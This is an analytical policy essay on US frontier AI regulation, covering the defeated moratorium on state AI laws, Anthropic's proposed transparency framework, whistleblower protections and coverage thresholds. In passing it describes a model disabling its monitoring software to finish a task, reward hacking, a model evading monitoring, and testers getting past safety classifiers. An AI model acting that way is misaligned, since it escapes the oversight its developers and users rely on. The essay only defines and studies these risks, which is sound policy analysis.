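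In late June, Blackburn and Cruz agreed on a weaker version that would have shortened the pause to five years. It would also have exempted general laws on matters such as child safety and the use of a person's voice or likeness, but only if those laws placed no "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Arnold and Bullock (2025), of the Institute for Law and AI, warned that this test would cause a lot of litigation and that the text seemed not to protect the laws it was meant to exempt.

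Blackburn withdrew from the deal late on 30 June. She said the clause could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", and that Congress should not block state laws until it had passed national laws on children's safety and privacy. Early the next morning the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it. Trump signed the rest of the bill on 4 July.

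The margin of the vote exaggerates the opposition to a ban on state AI laws. After the deal collapsed, Cruz himself urged senators to remove the clause, according to *US Senate Drops Proposed Moratorium on State AI Laws in Budget Vote* (Hendrix, 2025). The Center for American Progress (2025) also cautioned that the proposal failed because of how its sponsors had fitted it to the budget rules, and that many senators who voted to remove it did not oppose such a ban.

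Anthropic probably played only a small part in the moratorium's defeat. It was unusual among leading AI companies in opposing a measure its main competitors wanted, which made it harder to present the moratorium as something the whole industry needed. But it was Blackburn's decision that ended the compromise, and the reasons she gave were about children, musicians and privacy. Hendrix's list of opponents includes consumer groups, unions, civil rights groups and faith-based organisations, but no AI company. Albergotti had predicted in May that Anthropic's lobbying would probably make little difference, because the measure already faced major obstacles in Congress and the courts.

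Like Amodei, Blackburn would have let federal law override state law only after Congress had passed an adequate federal standard. They differed on what that standard had to cover.

### The later attempts

Support for a freeze continued after the vote. The White House's AI Action Plan, published in July 2025, criticized "states with burdensome AI regulations", and Cruz included a moratorium in the legislative framework he released in September.

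By October the dispute had become personal. Axios' *New AI battle* (2025) reports that Sacks accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was frightening people into rules that would serve its own interests. On 21 October, in *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) replied that the company agreed with the administration on most of AI policy and had disagreed about "a single proposed amendment" to the budget bill. That plays down the disagreement a little, since the House had already passed the moratorium and the White House badly wanted it. He repeated that a uniform federal approach was better than a patchwork and said he was ready to work on one with both parties. He also defended Anthropic's support for California's SB 53, rejecting the argument that such a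 law would help China and saying that the real danger was selling American chips to Chinese data centres.

On 11 December 2025 Trump tried to bypass Congress with an executive order. A president cannot repeal state laws, so the order directs federal agencies to challenge those laws and seek to preempt them, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order on National AI Policy Framework* (2025). It also revived Cruz's method of using broadband money to pressure the states, as AGORA's *Executive Order on Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* describes.

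The order did call on the administration to work with Congress on a single national standard that would override conflicting state laws. Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Executive Order on establishing the National Policy Framework* lists child safety, respect for copyright, a guard against censorship, and community safety as protections the standard should include. The list does not include tests or safety policies for frontier models. The order also reversed the sequence Amodei wanted, because agencies were to start challenging state laws before Congress had written anything to replace them.

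That month Anthropic again asked Congress for a federal transparency framework, as it prepared to comply with SB 53. It argued that a national law was needed "to ensure consistency across the country", the same reason the moratorium's supporters had given for freezing state laws. Anthropic did not mention the executive order or say whether the federal framework should override the California law it had just praised.

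Further attempts to ban state AI laws also failed, but some of the moratorium's supporters moved towards writing a federal rule. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, had defended the moratorium in committee in May 2025, arguing that AI is interstate commerce and Congress should regulate it. In June 2026 he and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, produced a discussion draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), which opens with a title on frontier AI governance. By October, Anthropic's own draft bill would have overridden some state AI laws too.

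## What would companies have to publish?

On 7 July 2025, six days after the Senate removed the moratorium, Anthropic published the details of the disclosure rule that Amodei had offered as an alternative to it. The *Proposed Frontier Model Transparency Framework* is two pages long and closer to an outline than a finished bill. It sets out rules for the safety policy, the system card and the company's certification of its own compliance. Anthropic intended the framework mainly for Congress but wrote that a state or an international body could also adopt it.

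### The safety policy

A company would need to have a Secure Development Framework (SDF), and be following it, before it deployed a model. The SDF would have to:

- identify the models it applies to
- describe how the company plans to assess and reduce catastrophic risks, including the standards it relies on, its tests of what the models can do, and its safeguards
- explain how the company can change the policy
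- identify the corporate officer with primary responsibility for it
- describe how employees can raise concerns about the policy, and what protects them from retaliation.

The company would have to post its current SDF on its public website in an easily accessible form and keep copies of each version for at least five years.

Anthropic defined catastrophic risks narrowly, as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and misaligned autonomy. Misaligned autonomy means that a model causes significant harm by acting on its own in ways that neither its developers nor its users intended. An example would be a model that caused such harm by disabling its monitoring software to finish a task. Companies would have to deal only with "unreasonable" risks of these kinds. Anthropic did not define "unreasonable", so each company would largely decide for itself how much risk was acceptable.

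The list leaves out cyberattacks, even though Anthropic had relied heavily on them in October 2024. This matches the company's own policy at the time. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) set capability thresholds for weapons and for automated AI research, but it kept cyber operations under "ongoing assessment" because Anthropic had not yet worked out where a threshold should be. Anthropic added offensive cyber operations to its proposal in June 2026, two months after it announced Claude Mythos Preview.

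Most of the SDF's required contents have close counterparts in the same version of the RSP. Anthropic already had a Responsible Scaling Officer and a way for staff to report violations anonymously. Its board had to approve changes to the policy, in consultation with an outside body called the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Under the July framework, a company could apparently satisfy the clause on changes by writing that its chief executive may amend the policy at any time. Anthropic had also made promises that it did not propose to require of others. It would post each new version before the changes took effect, with a log of the changes. About once a year it would pay for an outside review of whether it had followed its own procedures, and it would notify the US government when a model needed more than the baseline protections.

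### The system card

A company would have to publish a system card when it deployed a new model. The card would have to summarise the tests and safeguards that the SDF required, along with the test results. Anthropic did not propose a minimum length.

Anthropic's own system cards cover much more than this. The card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic (2025) published in May, also covers "reward hacking", in which a model exploits a loophole instead of doing the task properly, and the safety of models that operate a computer. Under the framework, a company could leave out both subjects unless its SDF covered them.

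Anthropic did not define "deploy" either, and a dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro shows why a definition would help. Google released the model to the public in March 2025 as a "preview", without a model card (another name for a system card). It published a six-page card three weeks later and a longer report in late June. *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’* (Nolan, 2025) reports that 60 British lawmakers accused the company of breaking its international commitments and asked it to treat a model as deployed once the public can use it. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. If a law did not define the term, companies could use the "preview" label to argue that their cards were not due yet.

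Anthropic gave two slightly different conditions for updating a card. The framework would require new documentation when a company adds "a substantial and new capability" to an existing model, while the accompanying post would require an update when a company substantially revises the model. Retraining a model to refuse fewer dangerous requests would be a substantial revision, but it might not add a new capability. In 2026, Anthropic addressed this case by proposing that a company also publish a card when it releases a model with materially weaker safeguards than an earlier model of similar or greater ability.

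Some upgrades would clearly have met the July test. In March 2025, OpenAI added image generation to GPT-4o and described the additional risks in its *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025). It is less clear whether Claude Opus 4.1, released that August, would have met the test. Anthropic's *System Card Addendum* (2025) describes the model as an incremental improvement on Opus 4. It met neither of the RSP's two conditions for requiring a full new assessment, which were a fourfold increase in "effective compute" (a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms) and six months of accumulated improvements from further training and similar methods.

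Anthropic tested Opus 4.1 anyway and found, among other things, that it cooperated with extreme misuse about 25% less often than Opus 4 in simulated conversations. Under the July framework, Anthropic's duty to publish any of this would have depended on whether Opus 4.1 was a new model or an upgrade to an old one. The addendum also corrected the original card's figures for a coding test, and Anthropic corrected the card itself four weeks later. The framework has no rule about correcting mistakes.

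### Redaction and self-certification

Before publishing the documents, companies could remove trade secrets, confidential business information, and anything that would materially compromise public safety or the security of the model. They would have to note each redaction or omission in the public version and briefly justify it.

Withholding details on safety grounds is easy to defend, because a detailed account of which steps in making a weapon a model can help with would be useful to someone who wanted to make one. Anthropic kept a list of specific weapons-related abilities that would lead it to strengthen its safeguards, and planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and an industry body but not with the public.

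The business grounds for redaction are more worrying, because "confidential business information" could cover almost anything a company wants to keep private. The framework does not require companies to give the government an unredacted copy, so no official would routinely check whether a redaction was justified. In the 2026 version, Anthropic dropped confidential business information as a ground but kept trade secrets. It also proposed that independent evaluators see the full documents.

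Companies would have to self-certify in two ways. Before deploying a model, a company would have to confirm that it has put its SDF into practice. It would also have to certify on its public website that it is complying with the SDF, and describe the safeguards it has applied. Anthropic did not specify who would receive the first confirmation, who would sign the public one, or how often the company would have to renew it. Nobody outside the company would have to check either statement, although intentionally false or materially misleading statements would be illegal. By June 2026, Anthropic wanted companies to certify their compliance to a government agency every year.

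A certification also depends on how the company reads its own policy. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without safeguards that its safety policy required. OpenAI replied that the policy required them only when a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed this model lacked. It also conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", Fortune (2026) reported. With wording like that, a company could certify its compliance in good faith while outsiders thought it was in breach.

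### An example

Suppose a company called Tarn meets the size thresholds and starts work on a model, Tarn 3, in January.

In January, Tarn's safety team drafts an SDF. Under it, Tarn will test whether the model can help someone with a basic scientific education make a pathogen, and whether the model tries to evade monitoring when it works alone. If the model scores above a set mark on the biology test, Tarn will add classifiers that block dangerous answers. Tarn posts the SDF straight away, because the framework requires it to publish the policy it is currently developing models under. The public can read the plan, including which officer is responsible and how staff can raise concerns. Tarn removes the exact biology questions, with a note explaining why, and keeps its internal arguments about where to set the mark private.

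**From February to May, Tarn trains and tests the model.** Its engineers begin using an early version to write code. In April the model scores above the mark on the biology test. The public hears nothing about this because no system card is due yet. If Tarn kept the model for its own use, it might never have to publish one, depending on whether internal use counts as deployment.

In June, Tarn adds the classifiers and confirms that it has implemented its SDF. On release day it publishes the system card and its certification. Readers learn that the model exceeded the mark, that Tarn added classifiers as a result, and that hired testers got past them twice before Tarn fixed the weaknesses. Tarn does not publish the testers' methods, the transcripts or the detailed scores.

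In September, a small upgrade makes Tarn's model faster and slightly better at mathematics. The upgrade adds no substantial new capability, so Tarn publishes nothing.

In November, Tarn lets the model operate laboratory robots. This is clearly a substantial new capability, so Tarn has to publish documentation that covers it. The same month, biologists complain that the classifiers keep blocking their harmless questions. In response, Tarn raises the threshold in its SDF so that Tarn 3 falls below it, and switches the classifiers off. Tarn follows its own procedure for changing the policy, posts the new version and certifies that it is complying.

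The framework does not clearly forbid this last change. The new SDF is public, but Tarn does not have to keep the old one online or say what changed. The old version stays in Tarn's files for five years, where an investigator could find it, and a journalist who had saved a copy in January could spot the change at once.

### Anthropic's reasons

One of Anthropic's three reasons for making these documents compulsory was that publication would keep researchers, governments and the public informed about the models in use, and help them tell responsible developers from irresponsible ones. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025), in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, gave a practical reason to publish such information instead of only sending it to regulators: citizens, journalists and academics are often the first to notice harm from a technology, and governments have limited staff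 to look for it.

Governor Newsom had commissioned that report in September 2024, the month he vetoed SB 1047. The group of academics and policy experts released a draft on 18 March 2025, according to the Office of Governor Gavin Newsom's *California strengthens its position as the global AI leader* (2025). In a response that week, Anthropic asked for essentially what it would request in July. It pointed out that no rule required frontier companies to have a safety policy, even one entirely of their own choosing, to publish it, or to document their tests, and that some therefore did not do these things. It thought governments could fix this in a "light-touch" way.

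The July framework covers less than the California group recommended. In their final report, Bommasani and colleagues wanted more openness about five subjects: where training data comes from, safety practices, security, testing before release, and how people use the models afterwards. Anthropic's framework covers safety practices and testing but not training data or later use. It also does not mention protecting models from theft, although Anthropic had praised the draft report for stressing this. A company could describe its security among its safeguards, but the framework does not specifically require it to.

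Like Amodei in his essay, Anthropic wanted evidence to inform later rules, since people disagree about whether and when AI could cause a catastrophe. This is a good argument for starting with disclosure, because people can accept it whether or not they fear the danger. But the companies would be supplying the evidence about themselves. Each would choose its own tests, so lawmakers might struggle to compare results across companies. Bommasani and colleagues thought that transparency was often insufficient without a way to verify companies' disclosures, and that developers alone could not fully understand a technology that was changing and spreading so quickly.

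The last reason, which the essay also gave, was to stop companies from withdrawing disclosures they made voluntarily. Some already seemed to be disclosing less. Besides the late Gemini card, Nolan reported that Meta's card for Llama 4 was about as thin as Google's first one, and that OpenAI had declined to publish a safety report for GPT-4.1, saying it was "not a frontier model". Its argument was reasonable, since OpenAI's own reasoning models did better on many benchmarks. Whether a law would have changed OpenAI's decision depends on how the law defined a frontier model.

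Anthropic gave this reason again in December 2025 when it welcomed California's SB 53, writing that companies could no longer abandon such commitments "quietly" as models improved or competition grew. Under a publication rule, a company in Tarn's position could still weaken its policy, but it would have to post the weaker version under its own name.

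## How would the rules be enforced, and how would they protect whistleblowers?

Under the July 2025 framework, nobody outside a company would check its certification, so its own employees would be the people most likely to know if it lied. Anthropic proposed making it illegal for a company to lie about following its published safety policy, the SDF. It expected existing whistleblower laws to protect employees who reported such lies, rather than proposing a new one.

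### Why a ban on lying would help

Many whistleblower laws protect employees only when they report something illegal. California's general whistleblower law, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, bars employers from punishing an employee for telling a government agency or a manager about something the employee has reasonable cause to believe is against the law. But breaking a voluntary safety policy is usually not illegal, so an engineer who told the authorities that her employer had skipped a promised safety test might have had no protection.

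A ban on lying would give an engineer something illegal to report. If her company skips a test that its policy requires but certifies that it is following the policy, the certification is false and breaks the law. Anthropic explained that the ban "creates a clear legal violation that enables existing whistleblower protections to apply". Self-certification therefore also helps whistleblowers, because it makes the company state that it is complying, and employees can report that statement if it is false.

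The two-page framework may go further than this explanation. It would require companies to "develop and follow" an SDF, so a company might break the law by violating its policy, even if it didn't lie about doing so. Anthropic's post does not mention that possibility and describes the ban on lying as a way to keep enforcement focused on "purposeful misconduct". Anyone turning the framework into a bill would have to decide whether violating the policy without lying about it is illegal.

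### Whether existing law works as Anthropic assumed

The reasoning holds up well in California, where SB 53 contains a similar ban. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that any employee can now report a misleading statement about a company's safety framework under section 1102.5. A federal ban should have much the same effect there, since section 1102.5 also covers violations of federal law. But it does not cover contractors, whom AI companies often hire to test their models.

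Federal law gives employees much less to rely on. Congress has protected private-sector whistleblowers one industry or subject at a time, and in 2012 the Congressional Research Service's *Whistleblower Protections Under Federal Law* counted such provisions in at least 18 statutes. None was written for technology companies. According to the Office of the Whistleblower Ombuds' *Gaps and Disparities in Whistleblower Law*, a guide from the House of Representatives, tech workers may be able to use laws meant for other purposes:

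- The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects people at publicly traded companies who report shareholder fraud. It might help a Google engineer if a false safety statement misled investors, but OpenAI and Anthropic were both private companies in July 2025.
- The Occupational Safety and Health Act deals with dangers at work, and an employee has only 30 days to file a claim of retaliation. A false statement about a biology test would rarely fit.

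It is also a crime to retaliate against someone for giving a law enforcement officer truthful information about a federal offence. But Anthropic proposed only civil penalties for lying, so that law would probably not protect someone who reported a lie.

A federal ban on lying would therefore have left many employees dependent on the law of the state where they worked. Some states have broader protections than California. New York, for example, protects contractors as well as employees, and lets them report a substantial and specific danger to the public even if nobody has broken a law.

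When Anthropic restated the proposal in December 2025, it added that it should be illegal to "punish employees who raise concerns about violations". A federal law with that clause would ban retaliation directly, wherever the employee worked. Anthropic did not say what a punished employee could claim, or how. The clause still covers only concerns about violations, so it would not protect someone who reported a danger that broke no rule.

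### Penalties and the 30-day cure period

The framework would let "the attorney general" seek civil penalties for material violations. This would presumably mean the US Attorney General in a federal law and the state's attorney general in a state law. The framework does not give employees, customers or competitors a right to sue. It also does not provide for investigators or technical staff, so the attorney general would depend heavily on tips from insiders.

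California's legislature added detail to a similar outline when it passed SB 53. The table uses the enacted text, from AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The penalties listed apply to large developers.

| | Anthropic's framework, July 2025 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Banned statements | Intentionally false or materially misleading statements about compliance with the SDF | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, its management, or compliance with the company's own framework |
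| Exception | None stated | Statements that were reasonable and in good faith |
| Penalty for breaking one's own policy | Unclear | Yes |
| Who can seek penalties | The attorney general | The state attorney general |
| Maximum penalty | Not stated | $1 million per violation |
| Time to correct a violation | 30 days | None |

The word "intentionally" could make Anthropic's proposed ban on false or misleading statements hard to enforce. If the word applies to misleading statements as well as false ones, the attorney general would have to prove what the company's managers knew. A company that certified its compliance without checking might escape liability. SB 53 is stricter because it excuses an honest mistake only if the mistake was also reasonable.

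A cure period makes sense for paperwork errors. If a company forgets to post the latest version of its policy, the public gains more from seeing the document within 30 days than from a fine. A cure period makes much less sense for deliberate lies, but the framework does not exclude them. A company might be able to lie for a year, correct the statement within 30 days of getting caught, and pay no fine. Anthropic did not say when the 30 days would start or whether a company could use the cure period repeatedly.

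SB 53 defines a large developer as one with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so the maximum fine for a single violation is less than 0.2% of such a developer's annual revenue. By June 2026 Anthropic wanted penalties tied to global revenue, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

### Three cases

The invented company Tarn, with its model Tarn 3, can show what the July framework would and would not reach.

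**Tarn lies about a test.** Tarn 3 scores above the mark on the biology test, so the SDF requires Tarn to add classifiers. Its managers don't want to, so they publish a false score below the mark and certify that the company is complying. The proposed ban on false statements clearly covers this, because the managers know the statement is false and it concerns compliance. An engineer in California who had seen the real score could report the lie with legal protection. The attorney general could then seek a penalty, unless Tarn published the real score and added the classifiers within 30 days. The ban would probably not apply if Tarn had lied about a test unrelated to its SDF.

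**Tarn honestly follows a weak policy.** In its SDF, Tarn promises to give the model a short biology quiz and allows release unless the model answers every question correctly. Tarn gives the quiz, publishes the result and releases the model, so it has kept its promise and told the truth. The attorney general could argue that such a thin document does not really describe how Tarn will reduce catastrophic risks, but the framework has no standard for judging that. An employee who thought the policy was reckless would have nothing illegal to report. Outsiders could read the policy and criticise it, and the framework relies on that criticism to make Tarn improve.

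**An employee finds a danger the policy does not mention.** An engineer discovers that Tarn 3 is very good at helping people break into water plants' control systems. Tarn's SDF does not cover cyberattacks, because the July framework does not require it to. Tarn has not lied or broken its policy, so the engineer has no violation to report to the authorities.

She could still complain inside the company, since every SDF must describe a process for raising concerns, and that process should also cover a missing risk. If Tarn fired her in breach of its promises against retaliation, its certification might be false and the attorney general might have a case. But Tarn would have written those promises itself, and a penalty paid to the government would not get the engineer her job back.

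### The AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Congress already had a bill that would help this engineer. Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced it in the Senate on 15 May 2025 with five co-sponsors from both parties, and Jay Obernolte introduced a companion bill in the House. The U.S. Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) would protect people who report violations of federal law connected with AI, or security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI technology. It would also protect people who report "any failure to appropriately respond to a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the failure is legal.

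The bill is also wider than Anthropic's proposal because it would cover current and former employees and independent contractors, and would not be limited to the largest developers. It would protect these workers if they took their concerns to a regulator, the Attorney General, a member of Congress or a manager with authority to act, but not if they went to the press.

An employee who suffered retaliation would complain to the Secretary of Labor and could sue in federal court if there was no final decision within 180 days. If she won, she would get her job back, double back pay, and compensation, including her legal costs. Her employer could not make her sign away these rights or force her into private arbitration.

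In *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026) support the bill but want several changes. They object most strongly to the words "failure to appropriately respond", which they say have no precedent in federal whistleblower law. An employee would have to show both that there was a danger and that the company had dealt with it badly. Tarn could reply that holding a meeting about the water plants was an appropriate response.

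Gitau and colleagues also point out that the bill leaves out staff of outside organisations that test models but are not the developer's employees or contractors. It does not cover reports of state law violations, so it would not help someone who reported a breach of SB 53. It is also unclear about whether double back pay includes shares, which is a large omission in this industry. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported data in which shares make up 44% to 57% of engineers' pay at Anthropic.

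Anthropic's proposed federal ban on lying would create a violation for employees to report, and the whistleblower bill would protect employees in every state who report it. Anthropic's proposal would also let the attorney general punish the lie itself, which the bill would not. But Smulison's article for the National Whistleblower Center, *The Future of AI Regulation*, describes both versions of the bill as still pending in Congress more than a year after their introduction.

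### SB 53 and its critics

California's SB 53 bans misleading statements and creates a narrow right to report dangers. Every employee can report a violation of the law, including a company's failure to follow its own framework, but only "covered employees" can report a danger that breaks no law. The statute defines them as those responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that kills someone. The Institute for Law & AI thinks this definition probably includes most employees whose work relates to AI safety, but a court could read it more narrowly.

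The danger must also come from a risk that a single incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage, and only certain kinds of incident count. The engineer worried about water plants would probably not qualify even if she were a covered employee. Under SB 53, a cyberattack counts only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and she is worried about people using the model to attack.

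SB 53 gives the employees it covers some strong protections. Large developers must let them report concerns anonymously inside the company, and must update them every month on their reports. The company's directors must normally see the reports and responses at least once a quarter. If an employee shows in court that her report contributed to her dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.

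The remedies are less certain. A court can stop the retaliation while the case continues and award legal fees, but the new provisions do not mention damages. The Institute for Law & AI expects that employees who sue will be entitled to them, while Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* predicts more litigation over what relief is available. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, a small sum for a large AI company. If a report concerns a danger but no violation, the attorney general has no clear mandate to act on it.

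Earlier drafts of California's AI law protected more whistleblowers than the final version, according to an investigation for the San Francisco Public Press, a local news organisation (Winshell, 2025, *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*). The drafts covered any employee, contractor, board member or corporate officer. Amendments between 2 and 5 September 2025, weeks before Governor Newsom signed the bill, limited the special protections to employees in safety roles and narrowed what they could report. The final law also cut the maximum penalty for catastrophic incidents from $10 million to $1 million.

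Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, a youth-led group that co-sponsored the bill, told Winshell that AI companies were worried about bad publicity and leaked trade secrets. He thought that if the law protected too many people, some would misuse it. Winshell could not find out who had asked for the changes. The office of the bill's author, Scott Wiener, said Anthropic had given "technical assistance", which does not show that Anthropic wanted the protections narrowed.

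Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft, said a whistleblower would need "a crystal ball" to know that a risk was large enough. The criticism is fair, because an employee can often see that a safeguard is failing without being able to estimate how many people might die. The law asks only for reasonable cause to believe that the danger is that serious, but that may not reassure someone deciding whether to risk her career. Winshell also found that federal laws for aviation, cars and railways protect contractors and let people report a much wider range of hazards.

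Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a danger before anyone gets hurt, and any employee can report a violation, such as a false statement about a test, whether or not it has caused harm. Winshell therefore went too far in concluding that the law generally leaves people unprotected until harm has occurred. Most of the law's "critical safety incidents" do require death or injury, but that term helps define which employees the law covers and doesn't limit what they can report. From January 2027, California's attorney general must produce yearly summaries of covered employees' reports. These should give the first official evidence of how much those employees use the law.

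Even under SB 53, an employee's protection can depend on which company policy she says was broken. Anthropic's compliance document for the law, the Frontier Compliance Framework, is separate from the RSP, which remains voluntary. In December 2025, Anthropic published its internal rules against retaliation for reporting breaches of the RSP. AIWI, a group that supports AI whistleblowers, welcomed the publication in *Anthropic Publishes Their (Partial) Whistleblowing Policy* (2025) but asked for the legal basis for Anthropic's claim that the law protects such reports. An employee who reports a breach of the compliance framework can rely on SB 53, but she might have to rely on Anthropic's promise not to retaliate if the company broke only the RSP and had not misled anyone about how it manages catastrophic risk.

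## Which companies would be covered?

Anthropic wanted its transparency rules to cover only the few companies that build the most capable AI models. To put that into law, Congress would have to decide how much computing power makes a model a frontier model and how much money makes a company large. Anthropic suggested thresholds in July 2025 and different ones in June 2026. California, New York and the European Union set their own.

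### The July 2025 examples

In the two-page framework, Anthropic proposed to cover AI companies that are developing frontier models, identified by a combination of computing power, computing cost, performance on evaluations, annual revenue, and spending on research and development (R&D). The framework would exempt start-ups and very small companies, using a threshold for either revenue or total R&D spending. It gives no figures for any of these criteria or thresholds.

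In the post accompanying the proposal, Anthropic gave examples of thresholds it had discussed internally: annual revenue on the order of $100 million, or R&D or capital spending on the order of $1 billion a year. It offered these as suggestions, asked start-ups what the thresholds should be, and wanted lawmakers to review them periodically. It gave no examples of thresholds for compute, cost or performance.

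The "or" between the two thresholds is also unclear. It could mean that a company is exempt if it falls below either threshold, so that only companies above both are covered, or that a company is exempt only if it falls below both, so that exceeding one is enough to be covered. Anthropic may also have meant that Congress should choose one of the two measures. The June 2026 version is clearer because a company meets its size requirement by exceeding either threshold.

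### The thresholds compared

A separate legal category for the most advanced AI systems is one of the few ideas that industry and government mostly agree on, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*. They have found it harder to agree on which systems the category should include.

The enacted text of California's SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, defines two levels of developer. A "frontier developer" has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" also had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year, including the revenue of any companies under common control with it. Only large frontier developers must publish a safety policy. The others have lighter duties, such as publishing a short report with each new model.

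New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, now uses the same two numbers. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), also exempts academic research at the state's universities. Illinois has adopted the same revenue test, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*.

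Under the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model that took more than 10^25 operations to train is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" (European Commission, *Article 51*). It is then classed as a model with "systemic risk", and its provider has extra duties. The Act has no revenue test. In June 2026 Anthropic adopted the EU's compute figure and combined it with two tests of company size.

| | Training compute | Company size | How the tests combine | Who can change them |
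|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2025 (examples) | No figure | About $100 million in revenue, or about $1 billion in R&D or capital spending | Frontier model and company size; the "or" is ambiguous | Not stated; periodic review |
| SB 53 (California) | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in gross revenue | Both, for the full duties | The legislature, on yearly advice from a state department |
| RAISE Act (New York), as amended | Over 10^26 | Over $500 million in gross revenue | Both, for the full duties | The legislature, on yearly advice from a state office |
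| AI Act (EU) | Over 10^25 | None | Compute creates a presumption; capabilities or a Commission decision can also suffice | The European Commission |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | Over 10^25 | Over $500 million in AI revenue, or over $1 billion a year in AI R&D | Compute and either size test | Not stated; an agency reviews them at least yearly |

California settled on its $500 million revenue threshold through bargaining. A legislative committee first added a threshold of $100 million to spare smaller start-ups, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The Assembly committee's later analysis, *SB 53* (2025), lists the increase to $500 million among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Neither analysis contains evidence that a company is more dangerous at one revenue level than at the other.

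### How the tests sort three companies

Three hypothetical companies show how the wording affects who is covered. A small lab has $150 million in annual revenue, spends $200 million a year, and used 3 × 10^25 FLOP to train its best model. A research lab has no revenue, spends $1.5 billion a year on AI R&D, and used 2 × 10^26 FLOP. A large retailer has $50 billion in annual revenue and runs its customer service on another company's model, but has never trained a frontier model.

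The next table assumes that both labs offer their models in Europe and would meet any compute, cost or performance thresholds Congress might add to the July 2025 examples.

| Do the main duties apply? | Small lab | Research lab | Retailer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2025, if one size figure is enough | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, July 2025, if a company must pass both | No | No | No |
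| SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act | No | No, only the lighter ones | No |
| AI Act | Yes | Yes | No |
| Anthropic, June 2026 | No | Yes | No |

The small lab would have had duties under the looser reading of Anthropic's first examples, but not under the 2026 version, whose revenue threshold is more than three times the lab's revenue. In Europe its size makes no difference. It could still try to contest its classification there by showing that its model lacks the capabilities the EU presumes from its training compute, an option described in Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

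The California and New York laws use revenue as their only test of company size. A research lab with little revenue could therefore spend heavily and train a model well above 10^26 operations without having to publish a safety policy. It would have the full duties only if it belonged to a corporate group with enough revenue. Excluding such a lab seems like a mistake, because a lab can build a dangerous model before it sells anything.

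New York's original law would probably have covered the research lab. The text published by the New York State Senate defined a large developer by its spending on compute, with thresholds of $5 million for a single frontier model and $100 million overall. The 2026 amendment replaced this with California's revenue test, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The change made the two states' laws more consistent but excluded companies like the research lab.

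The federal FRONTIER Act, as Obernolte and Trahan introduced it in July 2026, required developers to meet both a revenue test and a spending test. According to the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a "large" developer needed more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending, and a "very large" one needed more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending. These figures covered the preceding three years, as Policy Gradients' *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* explains. The research lab would have passed the $1 billion spending test within a year and still escaped the duties of both tiers. If either test had been enough, it would have counted as large. Trahan has since revised the bill (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

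The retailer is not covered anywhere, however large its revenue, because it does not develop a frontier model. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) confirms that in New York this holds for any company that only uses, hosts or builds applications on other companies' models. Adapting such a model would probably not bring the retailer under SB 53. The original training run counts toward whether a model is a frontier model, but a company is a frontier developer only if it has itself used, or intends to use, that much computing power.

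If the retailer spent $300 million training its own frontier model, California would immediately treat it as a large frontier developer, because the state's law counts all gross revenue, including grocery sales. Anthropic's 2026 version counts only revenue derived from AI, so the retailer would stay exempt until that revenue passed $500 million or its AI research spending passed $1 billion a year. California's rule looks better here, because a rich company can afford to comply whatever it sells, and the source of its revenue doesn't make its model any safer.

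### The case for regulating by company size

Lawmakers could base coverage on training compute alone, with no financial threshold. *Regulating the AI Frontier*, from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, gives good reasons for using compute. For a given type of model, compute correlates strongly with capability, and it is fairly easy to measure and verify. The largest training runs cost tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, so a high compute threshold automatically exempts small developers.

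But these advantages depend on how companies improve their models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) connects them to a period when developers made progress mainly by training at larger scale. Regulators could then track who was buying scarce chips and energy, and roughly predict what the resulting models would do.

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, published on the same day as Anthropic's framework, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan (2025) argued that this period was already ending. Ball had by then joined the White House science office, and Ramakrishnan teaches law at Yale. They proposed "entity-based regulation", in which whether the rules apply depends on the company's characteristics, such as its annual spending on AI.

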